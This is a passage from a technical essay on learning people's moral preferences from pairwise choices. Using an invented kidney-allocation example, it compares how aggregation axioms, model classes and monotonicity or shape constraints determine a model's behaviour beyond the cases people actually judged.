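L has waited longer than K and would gain more life-years, so all 100 judges prefer L. The model ranks K higher because its weights on both features are negative, about −0.03 per year waiting and −0.11 per life-year, although no judge counts these features against a patient.

This happens because the model has to convert vote shares into score gaps. N beats M by 80 to 20 after waiting nine years longer, and M beats K by the same margin after waiting only one year longer. Equal margins should produce equal score gaps, but a model based on waiting would make one gap nine times the other. The differences in life-years, 12 and 6, are closer to equal, so the model fits the votes better by treating fewer life-years as an advantage. It then gets L and K wrong, but they are so alike that this error worsens the fit barely more than predicting a tie would.

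A model that counted only waiting time would rank the patients N, M, L, K, which agrees with the majority on every pair. The pooled model therefore violates pairwise majority consistency too.

The original proof uses six candidates, made up of three on which two groups of judges disagree and a near-copy of each. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) reduce the number to four in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, and the invented patients follow their version. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) point out in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* that the original proof contains an incorrect set of weights, but the theorem still holds when the weights are corrected.

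Disagreement matters because it keeps the weights small. Fitting heavily penalizes a very large score gap on a disputed pair, since some judges chose the lower-scored option. Hollender and Kraiczy show that explicitly limiting the weights can cause the same failure with a single judge whose score is perfectly linear. Analysts who limit the weights to prevent infinite estimates therefore need to check that the model still agrees with the judge's clearest answers.

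Averaging weights fitted separately to each judge avoids the contradiction. If every judge's own linear score puts L above K, the average score does too, even for patients nobody has compared. The analyst needs to know who gave each answer and to have enough answers from each person. Unless the analyst rescales the weights first, people who answer more consistently also have more influence on the average, because their fitted weights are larger.

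### Two attempts to restore agreement

Ge, Halpern and colleagues propose a different rule that satisfies both conditions. It fills the ranking from the top. Each place goes to the candidate that wins the most head-to-head majority votes, among those that some set of weights could put there without contradicting a unanimous view. This fixes the order of the candidates in the data, but many sets of weights can produce that order, and they may rank new candidates differently.

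Nasipuri and colleagues keep a linear score but add a separate correction for each candidate. Their method finds the smallest total correction that makes the scores agree with every unanimous preference and with the majority on as many other pairs as possible. Majority preferences can form a cycle, so the method may have to drop some of them. It works for any set of judges and candidates, including judges whose own scores aren't linear.

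A new patient has no correction, so the method can score them only with the linear part. In the invented example, weights of 1 on waiting and −0.4 on life-years rank the four patients N, M, L, K without any corrections, and so satisfy both conditions. Suppose two new patients arrive, one of whom has waited a month longer and would gain one more life-year than the other. All 100 judges would prefer that patient, but these weights rank the other one first. Weights of 1 and 0 would rank the new pair correctly, but fitting to the four original patients does not favor those weights over 1 and −0.4.

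Nasipuri and colleagues recognise that the linear part can violate the conditions, and offer a second version that also penalises the linear part's errors. They tested this version on rankings of AI-written statements about public issues, with five people ranking four statements on each topic. The linear part reversed 0.44 per cent of unanimous preferences, compared with 2.24 per cent for an ordinary linear Bradley-Terry model. It reversed 1.72 per cent of the other majority preferences, compared with 22.71 per cent for the Bradley-Terry model. These are large improvements, but they were measured on the statements used in the fitting, so they don't show how often the linear part would contradict people about new ones.

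Hollender and Kraiczy do address new candidates. They first show that more flexible models, including polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks, can still contradict a unanimous view. They then extend Pareto optimality to every possible difference between two candidates, whether or not it appeared in the questions. A linear Bradley-Terry model meets this stronger condition if the differences in the questions all have the same length and point in all directions equally often, and at least two judges have different priorities.

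The proof starts with weights that contradict a preference all the judges share. Turning the weights towards that preference brings them closer to every judge's own weights. With evenly spread questions, this lowers the penalty for every judge, so the original weights can't have been the best fit. In the invented example, neither waiting nor life-years could then get a negative weight.

Both conditions on the questions matter. Even if the directions are spread evenly, the model's predictions can again contradict everyone's judgments when the differences are longer in some directions than in others. Analysts can equalize the lengths by rescaling each difference, but they may need to reweight the answers or collect new ones to balance the directions. Whether the directions are balanced also depends on the units, since recording waits in months instead of years multiplies every difference in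 waiting time by 12. Hollender and Kraiczy leave open whether there is a meaningful standard for balance and how many comparisons a real dataset would need.

A fitted model can violate pairwise majority consistency even when the questions are perfectly balanced, though Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this consistency is always desirable. With two groups of judges, it requires the model to follow the larger group entirely, so if one group grew from 49 to 51 per cent of the judges, its priorities would replace the other group's. For the kidney patients, this would mean that the 80 judges who care about waiting overrule the 20 who care about life-years on every disputed pair.

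The guarantee for new candidates also requires every judge to have a linear score. If all the judges ignored waiting time beyond 10 years, a model fitted to balanced questions about shorter waits would still favour a patient who has waited 25 years over one who has waited 24 and would gain slightly more life, even though every judge would choose the second patient.

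## What does each class of model do beyond the cases it was fitted to?

If nobody has answered a question about waits of more than 10 years, the points for a 25-year wait depend on the type of model the analyst chose. Pfister and Bühlmann (2024) point out in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* that any extrapolation requires an added assumption. Some analysts assume a formula that holds everywhere, such as a straight line. Others assume that a property of the curve continues beyond the data, for instance that it keeps rising or stays constant. Still others rely on a known mechanism, such as a law of physics. Analysts can also make an assumption without noticing, because many methods have one built in.

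This invented example compares four curves for waiting time to show how much the choice of curve matters. Each curve gives 0 points at 0 years and 4 points at 10 years, and each life-year still adds 0.2 points. The last column covers the earlier pair, in which A has waited 25 years and would gain 1 life-year, while B has waited 5 years and would gain 20.

| Invented example: points for waiting | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years | 40 years | Chance of choosing A over B |
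| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear: 0.4 × years | 2.0 | 4.0 | 10.0 | 16.0 | 98.5% |
| Logarithmic: 1.668 × ln(1 + years) | 3.0 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 6.2 | about 21% |
| Linear with a cap at 10 years | 2.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 14% |
| Quadratic: 0.6 × years − 0.02 × years² | 2.5 | 4.0 | 2.5 | −8.0 | about 2% |

The logarithmic and quadratic curves also differ from the line within the sampled range, so an analyst can use answers from that range to distinguish them from it. Suppose one patient has waited 10 years, and another has waited 5 but would gain 10 more life-years. The linear model predicts that the judge will choose the patient who has waited longer 50 per cent of the time, the quadratic 38 per cent and the logarithmic 27 per cent. If the judge's true curve were logarithmic, about 35 answers to such questions would give the analyst an 80 per cent chance of rejecting the line at the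 usual 5 per cent level. If it were quadratic, the analyst would need about 130. The line and the cap make the same predictions within the sampled range, so no number of answers from it could distinguish them.

Most research on the models below concerns measured quantities, such as crop yields, rather than scores inferred from choices. A model's construction determines how it extrapolates in both cases, but the error rates from that research don't carry over to scores for kidney patients.

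### Straight lines and polynomials

A linear model has a single weight for waiting, so it adds 0.4 points per year however far a case is from those it was fitted to. The standard error grows in proportion to the points added. If the weight has a standard error of 0.05, then 20 extra years add 8 points with a standard error of 1, and 40 extra years add 16 points with a standard error of 2. The advantage is eight standard errors in both cases, so the model's statistical confidence is no lower for the longer wait.

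Polynomials can bend, but small errors within the fitted range become large ones outside it. For example, many quadratic curves give 0 points at 0 years and 4 points at 10. Changing the squared term's weight from 0 to −0.01 while keeping those two values fixed moves the curve by at most 0.25 points between 0 and 10 years, but it reduces A's advantage over B in waiting points by 4. The chance of choosing A falls from 98.5 to 55 per cent. A further change to −0.02 gives the quadratic in the table and lowers the chance to about 2 per cent.

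That quadratic peaks at 15 years, after which a longer wait lowers a patient's priority. A patient who has waited 30 years scores the same as one who has just joined the list. This reversal happens because a parabola that bends downwards must eventually fall. People's answers need not suggest it, since the curve rises all the way to 10 years.

Higher powers are even more sensitive. As the value rises from 10 to 25 years, a squared term grows about 6-fold, a cubed term 16-fold, and a fourth-power term 39-fold. The highest power eventually dominates the score, although its weight is often among the hardest to estimate.

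### Curves that flatten

With a logarithmic curve, each extra year of waiting adds less than the one before. Every doubling of "years plus one" adds about 1.2 points. The curve has no ceiling, so a long enough wait can still outweigh any advantage in life-years. But A would need to wait about 58 years to draw level with B, compared with 14.5 under the linear model, so for a hospital the curve works almost as if it had a ceiling.

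The logarithm also fixes how quickly the curve bends. The first year is worth 1.2 points and the tenth only 0.16, and adjusting the single weight can't change that ratio. The curve would poorly fit someone who values the first ten years equally and discounts only later years.

Other curves approach a ceiling, but the data may not determine its height well. An exponential curve through the same two points could level off at 5 points or at 10. These two curves never differ by more than about 0.5 points within the sampled range, but beyond it the one with the lower ceiling gives A a 16 per cent chance and the other gives A 76 per cent.

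The same difficulty is extreme for a cap. Moving the cap from 10 years to 15 leaves every sampled score unchanged but raises A's chance from 14 to 55 per cent. The analyst therefore has to set the cap using another source, such as a direct question or an official rule. But a cap is a single number that anyone can understand and challenge.

### Trees and nearest neighbours

A decision tree divides patients into groups by tests such as whether a patient has waited more than 8 years. In the usual version, everyone in a group gets the same value. The group with the longest waits has no upper limit, so waiting even longer doesn't change a patient's value.

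Suppose a tree for the invented judge splits waiting time every two years and gives each group the average points of its sampled members. Everyone who has waited more than 8 years is in the last group and gets 3.6 points. B is in the group for 4 to 6 years and gets 2.0. The tree gives A a 10 per cent chance of being chosen, close to the 14 per cent for the judge with the 10-year cap.

The tree treats waits of 11 and 40 years as equal because the questions stopped at 10 years, even if the judge would give more weight to the longer wait. If the analyst had asked a judge with no cap about waits of up to 20 years, the tree would have given long waits a higher value, and its curve would have flattened later. A capped curve also treats 11 and 40 years as equal, but the analyst has to choose the cap and can be asked to defend it.

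Random forests average many trees, so their predictions are also constant past the data. *Regression-Enhanced Random Forests* (2019) notes that a forest's predictions always stay within the range of the values used to fit it. In its example of forecasting Iowa's 2015 corn yield, a forest's typical error was just over 10 per cent higher than linear regression's. *Stochastic Threshold Model Trees* (2020) notes that forests can produce step-like curves where data are sparse. Two patients with nearly the same wait may therefore get noticeably different scores if they fall on either side of a step.

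Some trees fit a line in each group instead of a constant. *Progression* (Buriticá and Engelke, 2024) compared ordinary forests with forests that continue linearly, on data simulated from square-root, quadratic and cubic curves. The linear version did much better beyond the data on all three, though it still missed the bend in the quadratic and cubic curves. These curves keep rising or falling outside the data, so the comparison favours methods that do the same. An ordinary forest, which stays flat there, would do better for a judge who gives no weight to further increases past some point.

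Buriticá and Engelke's method estimates the shape of the curve at extreme values and extends that shape beyond the data. On the simulated curves it did better than a straight-line continuation, although it overestimated the quadratic. However, its theory assumes that larger values become gradually rarer with no upper limit, as rainfall or temperature might, and a questionnaire that stops at 10 years provides no such extremes to fit.

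Andonovikj, Džeroski and Boškoski (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees*, report that trees with a constant prediction in each group often become overconfident outside their training data. Trees with a linear model in each group can extrapolate aggressively and with unjustified confidence, especially when a group contains few observations.

A nearest-neighbour model scores a new patient by copying or averaging the scores of the most similar patients in the data. With one feature, the prediction becomes constant beyond the range of the data because the same neighbours stay closest. With several features, the neighbours can change in odd ways.

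For example, suppose the two nearest patients whose scores could be copied are one who waited 9 years and would gain 1 life-year, and one who waited 10 years and would gain 8. If a year of waiting counts as much as a life-year in measuring distance, a new patient who has waited 25 years and would gain 1 life-year is closer to the one who waited 9 years. If the new patient has waited 40 years instead, the one who waited 10 years is closer, and that patient's score includes seven life-years that the new patient wouldn't gain.

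### Splines and their boundary rules

A spline joins several short polynomial curves into a smooth one, so it can follow a bend within the sampled range without making the whole curve depend on one high power. Past the last data point, its shape depends on the boundary rule, which analysts may leave at the software's default.

Suppose a spline reproduces the quadratic curve from the table exactly between 0 and 10 years. Beyond 10 years, the analyst could extend the last polynomial piece, continue in a straight line at the curve's slope at 10 years, or hold the value constant.

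| Invented example: rule after 10 years | Points at 25 years | Chance of choosing A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Continue the quadratic | 2.5 | 2% |
| Continue at the final slope, 0.2 per year | 7.0 | 67% |
| Stay constant | 4.0 | 9% |

Natural cubic splines, a common type, continue as a straight line beyond the boundary. This prevents the sudden reversal of a polynomial but lets the points grow without limit. The slope also depends heavily on answers near 10 years, and the analyst may have only a few of those. A slope error of 0.1 points per year produces an error of 0.1 points at 11 years and 1.5 points at 25.

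### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over curves, and people's answers narrow it down. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2026) explains how to use one with pairwise comparisons. In its example, Alice has three favourite room temperatures, one each for exercising, working and relaxing. A linear score could represent only a preference for warmer or colder rooms, while a Gaussian process can represent a score that peaks at all three temperatures.

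The analyst chooses a kernel, a function that determines how closely the scores at two points are related. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel:

k(x, x′) = σ² exp(−(x − x′)² / (2ℓ²))

Here σ² is the variance of the score before any answers, and ℓ is the length-scale, which sets how quickly the covariance falls with distance. If ℓ is 3 years, the covariance between the scores at 10 and 25 years is about four millionths of σ², so answers about a 10-year wait give almost no information about a 25-year wait.

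The formulas are simplest when the analyst observes noisy scores y directly. If X contains the sampled points, K their covariances and s² the noise variance, the prediction at a new point x* has

mean = k(x*, X) (K + s²I)⁻¹ y

variance = k(x*, x*) − k(x*, X) (K + s²I)⁻¹ k(X, x*)

Far from the data, k(x*, X) approaches zero, so the mean returns to its prior value, here zero, and the variance rises to σ². Pairwise choices make the calculation harder, and analysts often approximate it, but scores far from the data return to the prior for the same reason.

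This return can reduce the credit a patient gets for a long wait. Because comparisons determine scores only up to a constant, the method centres the sampled scores around the prior mean. If the invented judge adds 0.4 points per year and the questions cover 0 to 10 years evenly, the fitted scores run from about −2 to +2 and pass through zero at 5 years. A patient who has waited 25 years also gets a mean score of about zero, the same as a patient who has waited 5 years.

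However, the model also reports that it knows little about the 25-year wait. Simpson and Gurevych (2019), in *Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning for Crowds*, give a formula that includes this uncertainty in the predicted choice:

P(A over B) = Φ((mean score of A − mean score of B) / √(1 + V))

Φ is the cumulative normal curve, and V is the variance of the uncertainty about the difference in scores. Scores are scaled so that the variance of a person's own inconsistency is 1. As V grows, the probability moves towards 50 per cent.

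In the running example, A and B now have equal mean points for waiting, so B leads by 3.8 points for life-years. Without uncertainty, A's chance would be about 2 per cent. If the uncertainty about the difference has a standard deviation of 4 points, A's chance rises to about 20 per cent. This average includes curves that level off or turn, unlike the earlier average over linear weights.

The analyst can also choose a starting curve other than zero. With the same uncertainty, a process that returns to the linear curve gives A about an 83 per cent chance, and one that returns to the curve with a 10-year cap gives 34 per cent. Both predictions are less certain than those from the fixed curves, but who comes first still depends on the starting curve. The analyst should report V separately, because a prediction near 50 per cent could mean that the person is torn or that the model has almost no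 information.

A Gaussian process can continue a trend beyond the data before returning to its starting value. In a simulated example from Andonovikj and colleagues, a tree with Gaussian processes in its groups continued an upward trend beyond the data while its uncertainty widened. Data that lie close to a straight line tend to favour a long length-scale, which delays the return. Two analysts who treat the length-scale differently could therefore get different scores for a 25-year wait from the same answers.

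### Neural networks

Many neural networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. The function such a network computes is made of flat pieces joined at kinks. Far enough out in any direction, every unit either outputs zero or changes at a constant rate, so the network's output follows a straight line.

That argument doesn't establish how far out the predictions become linear. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved that as the inputs move away from the origin in a fixed direction, the slope approaches a constant, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/distance. The theorem covers extremely wide two-layer networks fitted to numerical values by gradient descent. In experiments with other networks, a straight line explained more than 99 per cent of the variation in predictions outside the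 data.

The same paper shows that these networks can recover a linear function if the data extend in every direction from the origin. In its experiments, the networks often failed when some inputs were always positive. Waits and life-years are never negative, so an analyst would at least need to subtract the average from each feature before relying on this result.

If the judge's score follows a curve, a model can fit it perfectly within the range and still be wrong beyond it. Suppose a network matches the invented logarithmic curve up to 10 years and then continues at its final slope of about 0.15 points per year. It gives a 25-year wait 6.3 points instead of the curve's 5.4, and gives A a 37 per cent chance instead of 21 per cent.

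In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) describe two conditions for correct extrapolation: the network must be able to represent the true function, and the data must be sufficient to identify that function. A ReLU network can represent a cap exactly because a cap is two straight lines that meet at a kink. But it can learn the cap only if the questions people answer include waits on both sides of the kink, and the invented questions don't.

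Networks built from other units extrapolate differently. Rocha and colleagues trained networks on the curve x² between −3 and 3. A network of sigmoid units, which have upper and lower limits, levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, although the true value at the edge of the data was 9. The plateau came from the units' limits, not the data. Because x² keeps growing, the network's error grows without limit. The output of a network of GELU units, which are common in language models, grew roughly linearly on both sides, even though each unit grows on only one.

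Adding layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network, can also stop the network's output from growing without limit. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proved that one such layer keeps the average output of an infinitely wide, fully trained network within a finite limit. In the paper's small experiments, ordinary networks continued the trend at the edge of the data, while the output of normalised networks quickly levelled off. However, the guaranteed limit may be loose, and the output can level off at a value the judge would reject.

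Some networks' predictions move towards a constant without such a change. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that, across eight image and text datasets, predictions often approached the best answer the network could give without seeing the input as inputs became less familiar. Rocha and colleagues attribute the contrast with the linear result to differences in the networks and their inputs. A kidney model with a few features and an unlimited score is closer to the linear case, so an analyst shouldn't count on its predictions moving towards a constant.

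Researchers have also tried to make classifiers less confident far from their training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* trains them to give uncertain answers on random noise, and *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class that receives most of the probability far from the data. In a kidney model, such a class could mean "no reliable prediction". The model would then overstate its confidence less, but the hospital still wouldn't know which patient the person would choose.

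### Four criteria for a defensible extrapolation

When the answers can't identify the correct curve, an analyst can still ask whether a model's behaviour outside the range is reasonable:

- **Right direction:** More of something that the person counts in a candidate's favour should not start to count against the candidate.
- **Bounded influence:** One extreme value should not be able to outweigh every other consideration.
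- **Growing uncertainty:** The model should become less sure of its ranking as candidates move further from the cases people judged.
- **A shape people can dispute:** The people whose judgments it represents should be able to see what the model does and say where it is wrong.

The next table applies these criteria to the usual form of each model.

| Model | Right direction | Bounded influence | Growing uncertainty | Open to dispute | Main cost |
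| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | Yes, if the weight has the right sign | No | Not relative to the gap in scores | Yes | A long enough wait outweighs anything |
| Polynomial | Not guaranteed | No | Only within the chosen formula | On a graph | Can reverse suddenly |
| Logarithmic | Yes, if the weight has the right sign | Nearly, over realistic waits | Only within the chosen formula | Yes | Fixes the rate of bending in advance |
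| Capped | Yes, if the slope has the right sign | Yes | No, if the cap is fixed | Yes | Ignores every year past the cap |
| Tree or nearest neighbours | Not guaranteed | Yes | No | A small tree is, a forest hardly | Usually treats 11 and 40 years alike |
| Spline | Depends on the boundary rule | Only with a constant boundary | Depends on the rule and method | On a graph | The boundary rule is easy to overlook |
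| Gaussian process | Not guaranteed | Yes, with common kernels | Yes, up to the prior level | With difficulty | Can pull long waits back towards average |
| ReLU network | Not guaranteed | No, unless modified | No | Hardly | Extends whatever slope it has at the edge |

The right-direction criterion is the easiest to add, since an analyst can impose a monotonicity constraint on many of these models. But the constraint would be wrong for judges whose preferences really do peak, such as the one who preferred medium-sized organisations. It also allows both the linear curve and the cap, so A's chance could still be anywhere from 14 to 98.5 per cent.

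Limiting a feature's influence is a moral choice as well as a technical one. It protects patients from an extreme value that nobody considered, but it misrepresents people who accept unlimited trade-offs. A limit on the points for waiting is easiest to defend when the person agrees that additional waiting should matter less after some length of time, even if they can't say how long.

A model whose uncertainty can grow outside the data can also exclude the right answer. Pfister and Bühlmann calculate upper and lower bounds by assuming that the slope outside the data stays between the lowest and highest slopes inside it. If the judge gives 0.4 points per year up to 8 years and nothing after that, the data include both slopes. The bounds (after slightly rounding the corner at 8 years) put a 25-year wait between about 3.2 and 9.2 points. For the judge whose cap begins at 10 years, where the data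 end, every observed slope is 0.4. Both bounds are then 10 points, but the judge's actual value is 4.

A capped curve does well on the other three criteria, and an analyst can make up for its false certainty by showing it beside the linear curve. The two curves give the same predictions for waits of up to 10 years and then diverge. The gap shows how much of the prediction depends on the choice of curve, and people can see which assumption they would have to reject.

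## Can people's stated principles supply the shape that the data leave open?

People who have judged only waits of up to 10 years may still have views about longer ones. They might say that a longer wait should never count against a patient, or that extra years should matter less after the tenth. Analysts can build such principles into the model so that its predictions beyond 10 years reflect people's views rather than a convenient formula or the software's default.

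*Shape-constrained Symbolic Regression* (Kronberger, de Franca and colleagues, 2021) applies this approach to engineering models. Engineers often know a system's general behaviour without knowing its exact formula. This knowledge can guide a model where measurements are scarce or missing, and later measurements can show whether the engineers were right. A principle about kidneys is one more judgment from the same person, so it may be as mistaken as their answers. But unlike a spline's default boundary rule, it can be backed by a reason that other people can dispute. For example, someone might stop counting waiting time after ten years because they think a longer wait reveals nothing more about medical need, and doctors could say whether that is true.

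### Never penalise a longer wait

Wang and Gupta (2020), in *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints*, made an early case for building ethical principles into models in this way. They considered principles such as "do not penalise good attributes" and "favour the less fortunate". In one of their examples, if two emergency department patients are alike in every other relevant respect, the one who has waited longer is treated first.

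Such principles are monotonicity constraints. If z is the feature in question and x stands for all the others, the score f meets the constraint when

f(x, z + δ) ≥ f(x, z) for every x, every z and every δ > 0

If the score is a smooth curve, its slope in z can never be negative. The other features stay fixed, so a patient who has waited longer can still rank lower because the transplant would add fewer years of life. Reversing the inequality gives a constraint for features that should never raise the score. (*Monotonicity* also has another meaning. *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* (2025) calls a learning method monotone if new answers in favour of a candidate never lower that candidate's score.)

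Wang and Gupta used data on 27,234 American law students to predict who would pass the bar exam from their undergraduate grades and their score on the law school admission test (LSAT). They imagined a school using the predictions to award places or scholarships. Although they fitted the models to 19,064 students, a neural network sometimes predicted a lower chance of passing for students with better results. It gave students with an LSAT score of 15 a better chance if their grade average was 2.7 than if it was 3.5, and students with an average of 2.5 a better chance if their LSAT score was 10 than if it was 15. A model made of many decision trees had the same fault.

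Wang and Gupta think the models may have overfitted in regions with few students. But they point out that accurate data can also produce such a reversal, for example if one large university gave every student an average of 2.7. A constraint would remove that kind of reversal, whereas more data would not.

They also fitted a generalised additive model, which gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results, with and without the constraints.

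| Model of law students | Monotonicity constraints | Accuracy on fitted students | Accuracy on new students |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Additive | none | 94.93% | 94.89% |
| Additive | grades and LSAT | 94.90% | 94.97% |
| Neural network | none | 94.97% | 94.89% |
| Boosted trees | none | 95.04% | 94.80% |

The constraints caused no meaningful loss of accuracy here. The two additive models differ by about four correct predictions among roughly 5,400 new students. But the test was weak, because if about 95 per cent of the students passed, predicting a pass for everyone would do as well as any of these models.

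In another experiment, Wang and Gupta predicted which of 30,000 credit card users would default. Only 122 people in the fitting data were three or more months behind on their payments. The unconstrained model predicted a lower risk for people five or six months behind than for those two or three months behind, and a constraint removed this reversal. Accuracy on new users barely changed with two features, but with 24 features and six constraints it fell from 82.02 to 80.86 per cent. Wang and Gupta attribute the fall to chance, because accuracy on the fitting data hardly changed. But the fall means about 70 fewer correct predictions among 6,000 people, which seems like a lot to attribute to chance if both models were tested on the same people.

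Kronberger and colleagues searched for formulas to fit 19 artificial and four real problems. Unlike ordinary searches, searches with shape constraints found formulas that obeyed the required shapes, but these formulas predicted less accurately. Polynomials with shape constraints had the best results on new data, although they were much longer.

### Signs in a linear model

In a linear model, a monotonicity constraint fixes the sign of a weight. In the earlier example with 50 answers and eight features, a feature with a true weight of 0.2 got a negative weight about 21 per cent of the time. If the analyst requires the weight to be at least zero, most of those estimates become zero, so the model ignores the feature instead of counting it the wrong way. If the person says a feature is irrelevant, the analyst can remove it.

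Sign constraints can also help when the analyst pools people's answers. In the earlier example with 100 judges and four patients, negative weights on both features led the pooled model to rank K above L, although every judge preferred L. If neither weight can be negative, the best fit gives about 0.16 points per year of waiting and nothing for life-years. The resulting order, N, M, L, K, agrees with the majority on every pair, but the model now ignores life-years, the only feature that 20 of the judges care about.

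With more flexible models, the analyst has to decide how far the constraint should extend. Kronberger and colleagues apply their constraints within stated limits for each feature. For a kidney model, those limits should include the longest wait the hospital might see, even if the questions only covered waits of up to 10 years. Some methods check the constraint only at selected points and can miss a reversal between them. Others calculate bounds on the slope over the whole region, which guarantees the right direction but may reject a good model because the bounds are too wide.

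### Direction without rate

A monotonicity constraint doesn't limit how fast the score rises, so it allows both the linear model and the cap. More specific principles narrow the possibilities. In the next table, the invented judge gives 0.4 points for each year of waiting, up to 10 years, and 0.2 points for each life-year gained. As before, A has waited 25 years and would gain 1 life-year, while B has waited 5 years and would gain 20.

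| Invented example: the judge's principle about waiting | Possible points for 25 years | Possible chance of choosing A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A longer wait never lowers the score | 4 or more | 14% to almost 100% |
| It never lowers the score, and each year adds no more than the one before | 4 to 10 | 14% to 98.5% |
| It never lowers the score, and years after the tenth count at most half as much | 4 to 7 | 14% to 77% |
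| Years after the tenth add nothing | 4 | 14% |

The second row describes diminishing returns. If a judge holds this principle, an analyst who chooses the linear model gives a long wait the most points that the principle allows.

Analysts should ask people about diminishing returns before assuming them. Statisticians have long fitted curves with this shape, and *Nonparametric Shape-restricted Regression* (2017) notes that, under economic theory, utility should rise at a decreasing rate. But that theory concerns how much people value what they receive, and a patient's moral claim need not follow the same curve. For example, someone who starts to count waiting time only after five years, because they think patients are then in danger, gives the sixth year more weight than the first.

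### Preferences that peak

Lee and colleagues report that when the staff of 412 Food Rescue saw each other's models, they discovered that some of them favoured mid-sized organisations and others larger ones. A rule that greater size must never lower an organisation's score would suit only the staff who favoured larger organisations.

Suppose the analyst applies this rule when fitting a model to the invented judge who thinks 500 clients is ideal. If the sampled sizes are spread evenly from 0 to 1,000, the rising curve closest to the judge's scores (by least squares) climbs until 250 clients and is flat after that. The model treats organisations with 500 and 1,000 clients as equal, while the judge would choose the one with 500 about 92 per cent of the time. The flat section could also lead the analyst to conclude that the judge's preference levels off at 250.

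The analyst could instead require the score to rise to a single peak and then fall. *Global Optimization Networks* (2022) calls this a unimodality constraint and extends it to several features together. It also describes constraints that make one feature matter more than another. But a unimodality constraint doesn't set where the peak is. If all the sampled organisations have fewer than 400 clients, the answers can't locate a peak at 500, so the analyst has to ask the judge where it is.

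### A model with two stages

The principles so far came from the person, and the analyst imposed them on the model. Cousins and colleagues proposed a model that can learn thresholds and other curves from the person's answers. It has two stages:

1. An editing function for each feature turns a patient's value into points. It can ignore the feature, apply a threshold, make further increases count for less, or leave the value as it is.
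2. A fixed rule combines the points and compares the two patients. With the Bradley-Terry rule, the difference between their totals determines the chance of each choice.

For the invented judge with the 10-year cap, the editing function for waiting applies the cap, and the one for life-years is a straight line. The second stage compares the totals and gives A the same 14 per cent chance as before.

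An editing function can also depend on another feature, which Cousins and colleagues call the context. For example, life-years could earn points only if a patient has no dependents. For the real participants, the researchers allowed one context feature per person and chose the one that best predicted some of the answers held out from fitting.

They derive the model from axioms about choice, which amount to the following in words:

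- Swapping the positions of the two patients doesn't change either one's chance of getting the kidney.
- The chance of choosing P over Q and the chance of choosing Q over R together determine the chance of choosing P over R.
- For any patient and any probability between 0 and 1, there is another patient over whom the person would choose the first with that probability.
- The effect of changing two features together follows from the effects of changing each one alone.

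The first three imply that every patient has a score, and that the difference between two scores determines the choice through an S-shaped curve. Adding the fourth makes the score a sum of separate editing functions. A weaker version of the fourth that exempts the context features lets the editing functions depend on the context.

To arrive at logistic regression, the analyst must also assume that every editing function is a straight line and that the S-shaped curve is logistic. So someone could accept all four axioms and still reject the straight line that makes A's wait outweigh B's life-years. Cousins and colleagues regard both linearity and monotonicity as assumptions that analysts must justify for each subject.

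The axioms still exclude people who prefer patient A to B, B to C, and C to A. The invented judge who ignored small differences in waiting chose this way, and a person who counts how many features favour each patient can too.

### What the kidney data show

Cousins and colleagues tested the model on 15 participants in one study, who gave an average of about 383 answers each, and 40 in another, who gave about 330. They also created five simulated judges with 1,000 answers each, using rules that Keswani and colleagues had heard in their interviews. For each real or simulated judge, they fitted the models to a random 70 per cent of the answers and tested them on the rest. They repeated this 20 times.

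| Model | First study | Second study | Simulated judges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-stage, logistic version | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Logistic regression | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Additive model with splines | 87% | 84% | 88% |
| Random forest | 86% | 85% | 87% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |
| "Bradley-Terry" | 90% | 78% | 77% |

On real people, the two-stage model's average accuracy was no more than one percentage point above logistic regression's, a difference of about one answer per person in the second study's tests. On the simulated judges the difference was four points, but Cousins and colleagues built those judges with thresholds and other rules that a straight line can't reproduce. The two-stage model did best for four of the five judges. The exception was the judge who only counted the features in each patient's favour, perhaps because that rule can produce cycles.

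The last row of the table could mislead readers, because logistic regression is also a Bradley-Terry model. The model that Cousins and colleagues label "Bradley-Terry" calculates each patient's score with a two-layer neural network. Its 78 per cent in the second study is therefore not evidence against the Bradley-Terry rule, which both models use. The network may have had too few answers to learn from, about 230 per person.

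The two-stage model's main advantage is that people can read its curves. For one participant in the first study, going from no dependents to one mattered far more than going from one to two. The two-stage model predicted 78 per cent of this person's answers and logistic regression 76 per cent. Logistic regression correctly found that dependents and alcohol mattered most and past crimes hardly at all, but it had to give the first and second dependents the same number of points.

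This difference could matter more beyond the sampled range. Suppose a judge gives 2 points for the first dependent and 0.2 for the second. A straight line through the scores for zero, one and two dependents has a slope of about 1.1, so it gives a patient with four dependents 4.4 points. If the judge would give nothing for the third and fourth, the correct figure is 2.2. At 0.2 points per life-year, the error equals 11 life-years.

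But the two-stage model wouldn't supply the correct figure either. Cousins and colleagues fitted a separate number of points to each value used in the questions. For dependents those values were zero, one and two, so the model has no number for a patient with four until someone adds a rule for larger values. The curve suggests that further dependents might count for little, but it doesn't establish this.

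The random split couldn't test such cases, because the fitting and test questions came from the same small set of values. Holding out every patient with two dependents couldn't test the model either, because the model would then have no points for that value.

The model's monotonicity constraint also restricts the fit less than a stated principle would. It requires each editing function to keep rising or keep falling, but the person's answers determine the direction, so a small or unlucky sample could still reverse it. To prevent this, the analyst would have to ask the person for the direction and set it before fitting the model.

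### Rules that people write themselves

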